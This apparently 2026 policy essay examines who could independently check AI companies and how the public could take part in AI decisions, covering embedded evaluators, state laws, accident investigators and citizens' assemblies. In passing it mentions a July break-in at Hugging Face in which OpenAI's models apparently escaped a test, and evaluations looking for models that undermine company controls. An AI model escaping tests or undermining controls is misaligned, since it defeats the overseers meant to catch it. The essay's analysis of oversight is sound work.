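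Better safety institutions would not have removed most of these objections. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody really works. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared AI would eliminate the jobs they were training for. A perfectly tested model could still take those jobs, and it would use just as much electricity. Persily traced some of the hostility to older distrust of technology companies, particularly social media platforms.

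A trusted regulator might not have reassured people about safety either. The United States had a dedicated nuclear regulator before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many Americans still opposed nuclear power afterwards. An agency can also lose the public's trust by approving something that later fails.

Neglect probably affected the form of the backlash more than its size. It left people to judge the July break-in from the accounts of the company that caused it, and to guess whether Amodei meant what he wrote. Some focus group participants wondered whether data centres would be used to spy on them, and they had no obvious authority to ask. Neglect may also help explain why so much of the anger was directed at data centres. Americans cannot vote on the release of a model, and no agency holds hearings before one goes on sale, but a data centre needs land, power and often a local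 government's consent.

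## Who could check AI companies, agencies and armed forces independently?

The independent experts whom Americans say they trust on AI would need an institution to work for. Its independence would depend on who appoints and funds it, and its usefulness on what it is allowed to see and whether it can stop anything or only write about it. Governments and companies have already tried versions of most current proposals, in AI or in other industries.

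### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failure behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that failure arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how well a company monitors the models it uses internally.

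Companies had begun to allow more access before the break-in. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not removed any information important to its conclusions.

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, with the evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides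 what falls into those categories.

In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which Anthropic did partly by using AI to do the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. The team took no payment from Anthropic. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

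Inside access led to a useful correction that no one could have made from Anthropic's public document alone. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed that figure. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

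However, readers cannot check METR's main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which may well be true.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The result would have been better evidence of the company's priorities than counts of staff or papers. METR had not reached any conclusion when Anthropic dropped the check, so there is no sign that the company was hiding a bad result. An evaluator with legal powers could have finished the check without Anthropic's agreement.

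OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine the company's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

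The fourth group, Transluce, published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to give them more access than it first promised. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one purpose of inside access is to find problems before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

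OpenAI also limits assessors' conversations with its staff. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on its approved list. In October, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the reason was how he communicated with METR, so few employees are likely to approach an assessor on their own.

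Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company cannot take away. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR has been open about such problems, disclosing that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

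A bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand documents and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Even these powers do not always work. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators such as METR are therefore valuable sources of information, but it would be a mistake to treat them as regulators.

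### State laws and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is what Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 minutes, but the law doesn't let any state official block a model.

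New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The law now mostly requires disclosure, including reporting incidents within 72 hours to a new state office.

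SB 53 also protects employees who manage critical risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law probably does not protect employees who talk to METR or another outside researcher. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential, so that the law would not shield an employee who passed designs to a rival.

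Employees who are protected from dismissal can still suffer career damage, which financial rewards could help offset. Under a 2010 law, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Because that system requires a violation and a fine, an AI researcher who warned that a legal release was dangerous would earn nothing under it. Rewards would therefore help mainly once AI companies face stricter rules.

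### Investigating accidents and paying for them

Barkett and colleagues recommend a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes independently of both the airline industry and the Federal Aviation Administration. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress funds the board. The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes. This limit also helps, because investigators who do not write the rules can more easily criticise them.

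After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to investigate. An AI equivalent of the NTSB could have investigated without OpenAI's consent, but it would have needed the models' logs, the exact versions involved and records of what managers knew. A company can delete a log far more easily than an airline can hide wreckage, so the law would also have to require AI companies to keep such records.

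The United States has tried something similar for hacking. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, by executive order in 2021. In 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from stealing American officials' emails, and called the company's security culture inadequate. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked in the technology industry. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were studying another Chinese intrusion. An AI investigator would last longer if Congress created it by law.

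Legal liability could give companies a reason to prevent accidents, and it requires no new agency. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused could justify giving up as much as $1 billion in sales to remove a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster.

That works only if the company can pay. A start-up worth $2 billion could cover at most 2% of the cost of such a disaster. Compulsory insurance would raise that share, and insurers could require testing before covering a model. American nuclear operators must already carry insurance and share the cost of a very large accident, up to a legal limit. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, so insurance suits common harms such as data leaks much better than a catastrophe that has never happened.

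### A testing agency that politicians cannot steer

Within government, the most obvious proposal is to give CAISI much more than its current $10 million a year and protect it from political pressure. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

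Fees from AI companies could fund the agency. If six companies each paid $50 million a year, it would have $300 million a year, and each company's fee would equal about an eighth of 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. Reviews have become faster, but critics worry that the FDA now treats the companies as clients. A fixed fee set by Congress would carry less of that risk than one the companies periodically renegotiate.

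Protecting the agency from political direction is harder. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its results by a deadline. But in 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss the single head of a powerful regulator at will. The more power Congress gives a testing agency, the harder it may be to protect its director from dismissal. A duty to publish would be more reliable, because a new director would also have to obey it.

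Congress could also revive its Office of Technology Assessment. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year, but never repealed the law that created it. A board of 12 legislators, six from each party, oversaw the work. A revived office could help members of Congress judge whether a company's warnings or assurances were plausible. It could not stop an AI project by itself, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019. The case for revival is therefore modest but reasonable, and rests on the office's low cost and its accountability to both parties.

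In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a much larger role for CAISSI, then called CAISI. Its blueprint for a federal law would require testing before release and annual outside audits, and would replace state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint's main weakness is that the agency could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the agency missed its deadline.

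This is weaker than American drug law before 1962, under which Frances Kelsey could at least refuse to approve thalidomide. The deadline also means the agency would need enough staff to test every model in time. If companies released 36 models a year and the agency could test only 24, a third would reach the public without a completed test.

Khan's other main objection is that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, but the agency would need years to develop tests for some of the risks that the blueprint covers, such as loss of control. In the meantime, California's law would be gone, with no replacement. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule until its federal replacement was working.

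The audits have a flaw too. They would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Khan suggests that companies file full versions of their safety reports with a regulator, which could judge whether the redactions were justified. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier companies to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

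Anthropic published a plan eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed FAA-style testing, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Of the two plans, only Anthropic's would give a public official the power to refuse a release, but it would also require an agreed test that a model can fail, and no such test exists yet.

### Could the industry regulate itself?

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Trump administration's director of national intelligence, may instead allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This would be part of the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House created to implement its Accord with six AI companies.

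Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the financial version well. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by the more than 3,000 American brokerage firms it oversees. It can examine their records, fine them or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because firms generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

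FINRA has a mixed record. It and the SEC failed to notice Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, although they supervised his brokerage for years. But FINRA does remove many dishonest brokers, and it would probably do much less without the SEC's oversight and the law that makes membership compulsory.

Finance has also tried voluntary supervision. From 2004, the SEC supervised the five largest investment banks under a programme they could join or leave at will. By late September 2008, each had collapsed, been taken over or become a more strictly regulated kind of company. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". The White House Accord resembles this programme much more than it resembles FINRA.

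The small number of members would be a further problem for a self-regulatory AI body. FINRA can expel a broker without losing much income, but a body with six members would lose perhaps a sixth of its budget if it expelled one. Its members could also write standards that suited them and excluded smaller competitors. They would need protection from antitrust law, as September's lawsuit over the proposed slowdown shows. Such a body could still be useful for writing technical standards quickly, if a public agency could reject them and every frontier company had to join.

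### Checks on the armed forces

Private evaluators and state officials cannot examine secret weapons, so military AI needs checks from people with security clearances who do not answer to the buyers. Federal law already prevents a major weapon from going into full production until the Pentagon's independent testing office has reported on tests of the weapon under realistic conditions. The report does not have to be favourable, but Congress sees it before the largest sums are spent.

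This rule suits missiles and aircraft better than AI, which often arrives as a software update to equipment troops already have. Congress could extend the rule to software that selects targets, with a waiver for urgent needs, and require commanders to report when they use the waiver. Congress could also set a minimum number of staff for the office, so that a defence secretary could not halve it again.

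Congress has been more willing to ask for information than to set limits. It requires annual reports on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or used. In December 2024, it declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of policy with no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, and it would not have covered an AI system that gives a president false warning of an attack.

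Suppliers can set conditions in their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. But a supplier cannot easily see how the armed forces use its model on classified networks, and a rival may accept the work without conditions. If Congress wrote the same limits into law for every supplier, a careful company would not lose business by insisting on them. Such a law would also answer the Pentagon's fair complaint that private companies should not decide how a democracy fights.

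National limits do not bind an enemy, which is the main reason for international talks. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

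The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one country can block a strong text. The same forum did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. When it failed to ban landmines, a group of governments negotiated a treaty elsewhere, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries announced in 2025 that they were leaving. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on landmines. An inspector can examine a drone and still not know whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an army could change that software overnight.

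### A scientific panel for the world

The United Nations General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General chose them from an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections.

The panel's main task is to summarise research in an annual report that informs policy without telling governments what to do. The Assembly asked for the first report in time for a conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face became public that same month, which shows how quickly an annual summary can become outdated. The panel can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects between reports.

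The panel has no right to examine a company's models, and its remit excludes military AI. It is most useful to the many countries that have no testers of their own and would otherwise rely on the companies or the American or Chinese government to tell them about the risks. The United States, which has most of the leading companies, opposes the panel and so is less likely to act on its findings.

### Information or authority

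Most of these proposals would produce information, and few would let anyone stop a model or a weapon:

| Proposal | Who appoints it | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | The company | No | No |
| State disclosure laws | State governments | Yes, in set reports | No |
| Accident investigator | President and Senate | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's federal plan | Government | Yes | No |
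| Anthropic's federal plan | Government | Yes | Yes, a release |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Mostly its members | Yes, from members | Yes, by suspending a member |
| Pentagon testing office | President and Senate | Yes | Full production, until it reports |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | No | No |

Information can still change decisions. Microsoft promised to put security first after the cyber board criticised it, and METR's reports give legislators better evidence than a company's own account. But a company can still release a model despite a critical report. Information is most effective when a court, customer, legislature or other outside party is able and willing to act on it.

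Giving a regulator more power to block AI models also gives companies more reason to influence it, and they already know more about their models than any official does. The FAA could have kept the 737 MAX from carrying passengers, but it left much of the safety analysis to Boeing. Khan warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to pressure from the most technically capable company. Requiring the agency to publish proposed changes and answer objections would make such pressure easier to see.

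Regulators can also delay useful products. An official who approves a dangerous model will face hearings, but one who delays a model that would have helped doctors rarely will, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. This gives a powerful agency a lasting reason to be too cautious, much as competition gives companies a reason not to be cautious enough.

A limited power to stop releases would reduce both dangers. An agency might be allowed to delay a model for 60 days if it published its reasons, but need a court's approval for a longer delay. The company could challenge a weak case, and outsiders could see when the agency had let a doubtful model through. Sixty days would be too short for the hardest problems, and judges would need expert help to understand the evidence. But the agency would have to defend its decisions in public, which no AI company currently has to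 do when it decides to release a model.

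## How could the public take part in decisions about AI?

A regulator that defended its decisions in public would still be deciding how much danger other people should live with. Suppose its testers find that a new model will speed up medical research but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone shut down a city's hospitals. Engineers are the right people to estimate that chance, but they aren't trained to judge whether patients should accept it in return for earlier medicines. The company selling the model has a financial interest in the answer. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr would have left the choice to the public.

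Voters already have some say over AI because they can remove a legislator who gets it wrong. But each voter has to weigh AI against taxes, schools and other issues, and companies settle many questions about AI without waiting for a law. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises a July 2026 statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. The statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, makes a similar complaint about companies' rules for how AI behaves, which a few people often write in private.

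People who call for public participation often mix three aims: better information, legitimacy and power. A county that asks residents which mistakes its chatbot makes is looking for information. If it lets them question officials and then explains its decision, it may gain legitimacy, meaning that even residents who opposed the decision accept it as fair. Residents have power only if the county must do what they decide or cannot go ahead without their approval. A company could learn a great deal from interviewing thousands of its customers without giving them any more power to delay a launch.

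### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss technical university held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers obtained 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland from the Federal Statistical Office and sent each a questionnaire and an invitation. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then held a lottery weighted in favour of volunteers from under-represented groups, and drew replacements for those who declined.

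| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered for four days | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates and people from Vaud were more likely to volunteer, and people on the right were less likely to. The lottery left graduates underrepresented and only partly corrected the other two imbalances. It also cannot balance traits that nobody measured. Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and people willing to give up two weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in such traits.

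On the first day, members learned about AI and agreed on rules for their discussions. They then chose five main issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by people, and long-term funding for research. The university that hosted the assembly does AI research and could benefit from such funding. The funding proposal would carry more weight if someone else had chosen the speakers, though this doesn't mean the university steered the members. The university also convened the assembly on its own initiative, so no official was obliged to respond to the proposals.

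### An American county and the Belgian government

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly with a closer link to government. In 2025, local journalists revealed that city employees in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Two county councillors then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), 29 residents met over three weekends in spring 2026. They received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports around 40 hours of work, so the pay was about $12.50 an hour, less than the state's minimum wage.

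The size of the group is uncertain. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the work. If 11 of them dropped out, the final voters may have been less representative than the group the organisers selected.

The assembly's members heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employee. The county executive kept staff away to protect its independence. This was a mistake, because members were writing rules for those employees and could not ask them how they used the software. Some members were surprised to learn how much AI the county already had, including a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

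Thirty-five recommendations passed, each of which needed 80% support. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, people to make all final decisions, and an oversight board to classify each system by risk and plan audits. A proposal to use AI to help employees rather than replace whole departments got 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

The high threshold makes the result less likely to be due to chance. In a group this small, a bare majority could easily be an accident of who was drawn. But if the county's residents were evenly divided on a question, the chance that at least 24 of 29 randomly chosen people would support the same side is about one in 1,800. Because discussion changes people's minds, the vote is better evidence of what residents would think after studying the subject than of what they think now.

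The council received the report on 8 July, and councillors said they would consider making the recommendations law. According to the Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, they were expected to state which proposals they would adopt or reject and why. A duty to give reasons is weaker than a duty to adopt the recommendations, but it lets residents see when officials have ignored one without good reason.

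Belgium's government held a national panel on AI in early 2024, during the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, but the panel had no such promise of a detailed answer. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that organisers sent 16,000 invitations to select 60 people. They met for three weekends and agreed on nine messages, which Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes as a general direction rather than specific measures. One message was that AI should help workers without replacing them.

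The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Negotiators had agreed on the act in December 2023, before the panel first met, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the members presented their conclusions to politicians. The members had written that they now expected decision-makers "to do their share of the work". The prime minister thanked them and said, "Now it is up to us to continue the work," according to Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

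Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they conclude that the organisers' framing led members towards policies that suited large technology companies. They call this "citizenwashing", which means using a consultation to make an existing policy look as if the public had asked for it.

The panel's final text supports only part of this criticism. Members asked for more European investment in AI, which was already EU policy, but they also wrote that monopolies such as OpenAI's could endanger democracy, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. Large companies are unlikely to have chosen those passages. The panel's timing is stronger evidence against the organisers than its text, because a government that wanted advice on the AI Act would have asked for it before it finished negotiating.

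### How often do officials follow the advice?

In 2020, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a review of assemblies and similar bodies on all subjects. The review had information on what happened to the recommendations of 55 of them. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, and none in 11%.

These figures probably overstate the influence of assemblies. Officials who follow advice are more likely to keep a record of it, and many of the cases were about local matters such as planning, where following advice is easier than it would be with AI. Officials can also adopt a recommendation that didn't influence them. For example, a county may already have been planning to label its chatbots when an assembly recommended it.

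A government can ask the public for proposals and then only partly follow them, as happened in France with climate policy. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens spent nine months working out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and weakened others. In February 2021, the citizens gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

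The best evidence that an assembly can change a decision comes from Ireland, where politicians had avoided reforming the country's strict abortion law for decades. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended a much more liberal law. Its recommendation gave politicians a reason to hold a referendum, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Irish voters don't automatically approve changes that come from assemblies, though. In 2024, they rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality, after the government had altered the wording.

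A referendum also answers an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite. Lafont argues that giving power to a few randomly chosen people requires everyone else to defer to them blindly. Those people never stood for election, and nobody can vote them out. This argument is strong against letting 40 people write binding law, but much weaker against an assembly that advises a parliament or drafts a question for voters.

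In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee had already recommended one in its first interim report, so the government had not acted quickly even in the country with the most encouraging record. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. Such a body could return to a subject as the technology changed and ask officials what they had done with its last recommendations.

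### Public input into AI models

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether ordinary people could write a model's "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used a website called Polis to agree with, disagree with or skip short statements, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

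The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers looked for statements that both groups supported, removed duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles. They left out statements that divided people, such as one that put the common good ahead of individual rights. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

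Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two did about equally well at mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine traits, including age, disability and race.

Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the improvement came from asking the public, because Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing principles about impartiality themselves. The experiment is better evidence that a company can use the public's principles without making its product worse, which removes one excuse for not asking. The company also kept a lot of discretion, because researchers chose the voting threshold and wrote the final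 wording.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, which it credited to the public's version. But Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself. In 2025, the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, but the users had no vote on what Anthropic did with their answers, and the survey left out people who dislike AI too much to use it.

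In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported. In a successor project in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and made some.

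Meta has held larger discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries joined its small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Yet in August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Few people would have approved that rule, but Meta had asked the public about other subjects, and nobody outside the company could see the guidelines and object.

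### Trusts and foundations

Two leading AI companies have bodies meant to protect interests beyond those of their shareholders. Anthropic announced one of them, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The company chose the first trustees, who choose their successors.

The Trust has used this power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Trust cannot block a model, but a board with a majority of its appointees could. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees are more independent of profit than ordinary directors, but the public did not choose them and cannot replace them.

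OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can require the company to hold back a model. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most of them also sit on the company's board, so in practice they are often supervising themselves.

The non-profit's board has used its most drastic power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors objected. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid, and never presented the dismissal as a decision on the public's behalf. But any future board that considers stopping a valuable release will remember that this board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and still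 could not make its decision last.

Voters have a little more influence over OpenAI through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025, they allowed the company to restructure only after it accepted conditions, including that its safety committee could stop a release. People in other states and countries could not vote for either official.

Either company could give the public a more direct role without handing over control. For example, Anthropic could let an assembly chosen by lot select one of the trustees, and require that trustee to report in public every year. That trustee could not outvote the others, but could tell the public when the other trustees had ignored a serious objection.

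### Whose public?

Anthropic's 2023 constitution came from Americans, but people use Claude all over the world. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes a global assembly. In Landemore's plan for building up to one, AI models would first interview hundreds of millions of people within months and draft a set of principles. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online, and national assemblies would feed into a global one.

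The plan's quickest stage is its weakest, because the companies that the principles are supposed to restrain would run the interviews, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than the average person's in any of 88 countries. Summaries by such models could leave out the disagreements that a global consultation is supposed to find.

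In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global assembly to help countries slow AI development together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters would all prefer to catch a stag together, but each settles for a hare if they expect the others to give up. On this view, companies and governments mainly need assurance that their rivals are also waiting. Inspectors could check the facts, and an assembly independent of governments and companies could be a witness that all sides trust.

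This depends on whether governments prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. If American leaders would rather race even when they are certain that China has stopped, assurance will not change their minds. They would also find a fair lottery hard to accept, because in an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to world population, about four would be American, 17 Chinese and 18 Indian. The United States has already objected to a UN scientific panel, even though it can only summarise research. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, which would make the assembly less credible.

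National citizens' assemblies avoid some of these problems but leave out foreigners who bear the risk. Several countries could partly fix this by each putting the same question to its own assembly. If assemblies in Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the United States all rejected the same use of AI, a company could not easily dismiss the result as one culture's preference.

Public participation is even harder for military AI, because an assembly cannot publish a recommendation based on secret test results. But many of the most important questions do not depend on secrets. Citizens can discuss whether a machine may choose a human target without a person's approval, or how much risk to civilians is tolerable when soldiers' lives are in danger, without knowing how a particular drone works. Legislators could turn the citizens' answers into limits. Testers with security clearances could then check whether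 a weapon stays within those limits, though the public would still have to trust the testers.

### What to ask the public

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk, and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. It recommends that specialists diagnose technical failures, because the work is urgent and some of the details could help attackers. Officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand.

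The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows which decisions the public could help make. Only specialists could find out how OpenAI's models had escaped the test, and Hugging Face needed their help within hours. But a year earlier, an assembly could have considered whether companies should be allowed to test their models' hacking skills on systems connected to the internet, and what they would owe anyone they harmed. Afterwards, another could have used the investigators' findings to judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

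The debates in Snohomish County show why the division is sensible. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. No single figure suits every system, because a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a program that suggests newsletter headings but terrible in one that advises emergency operators. Members were well placed to say that mistakes matter more in emergency calls than in newsletters, and specialists could then work out how to measure each kind. The assembly's proposal for an oversight board that classifies systems by risk came close to this arrangement.

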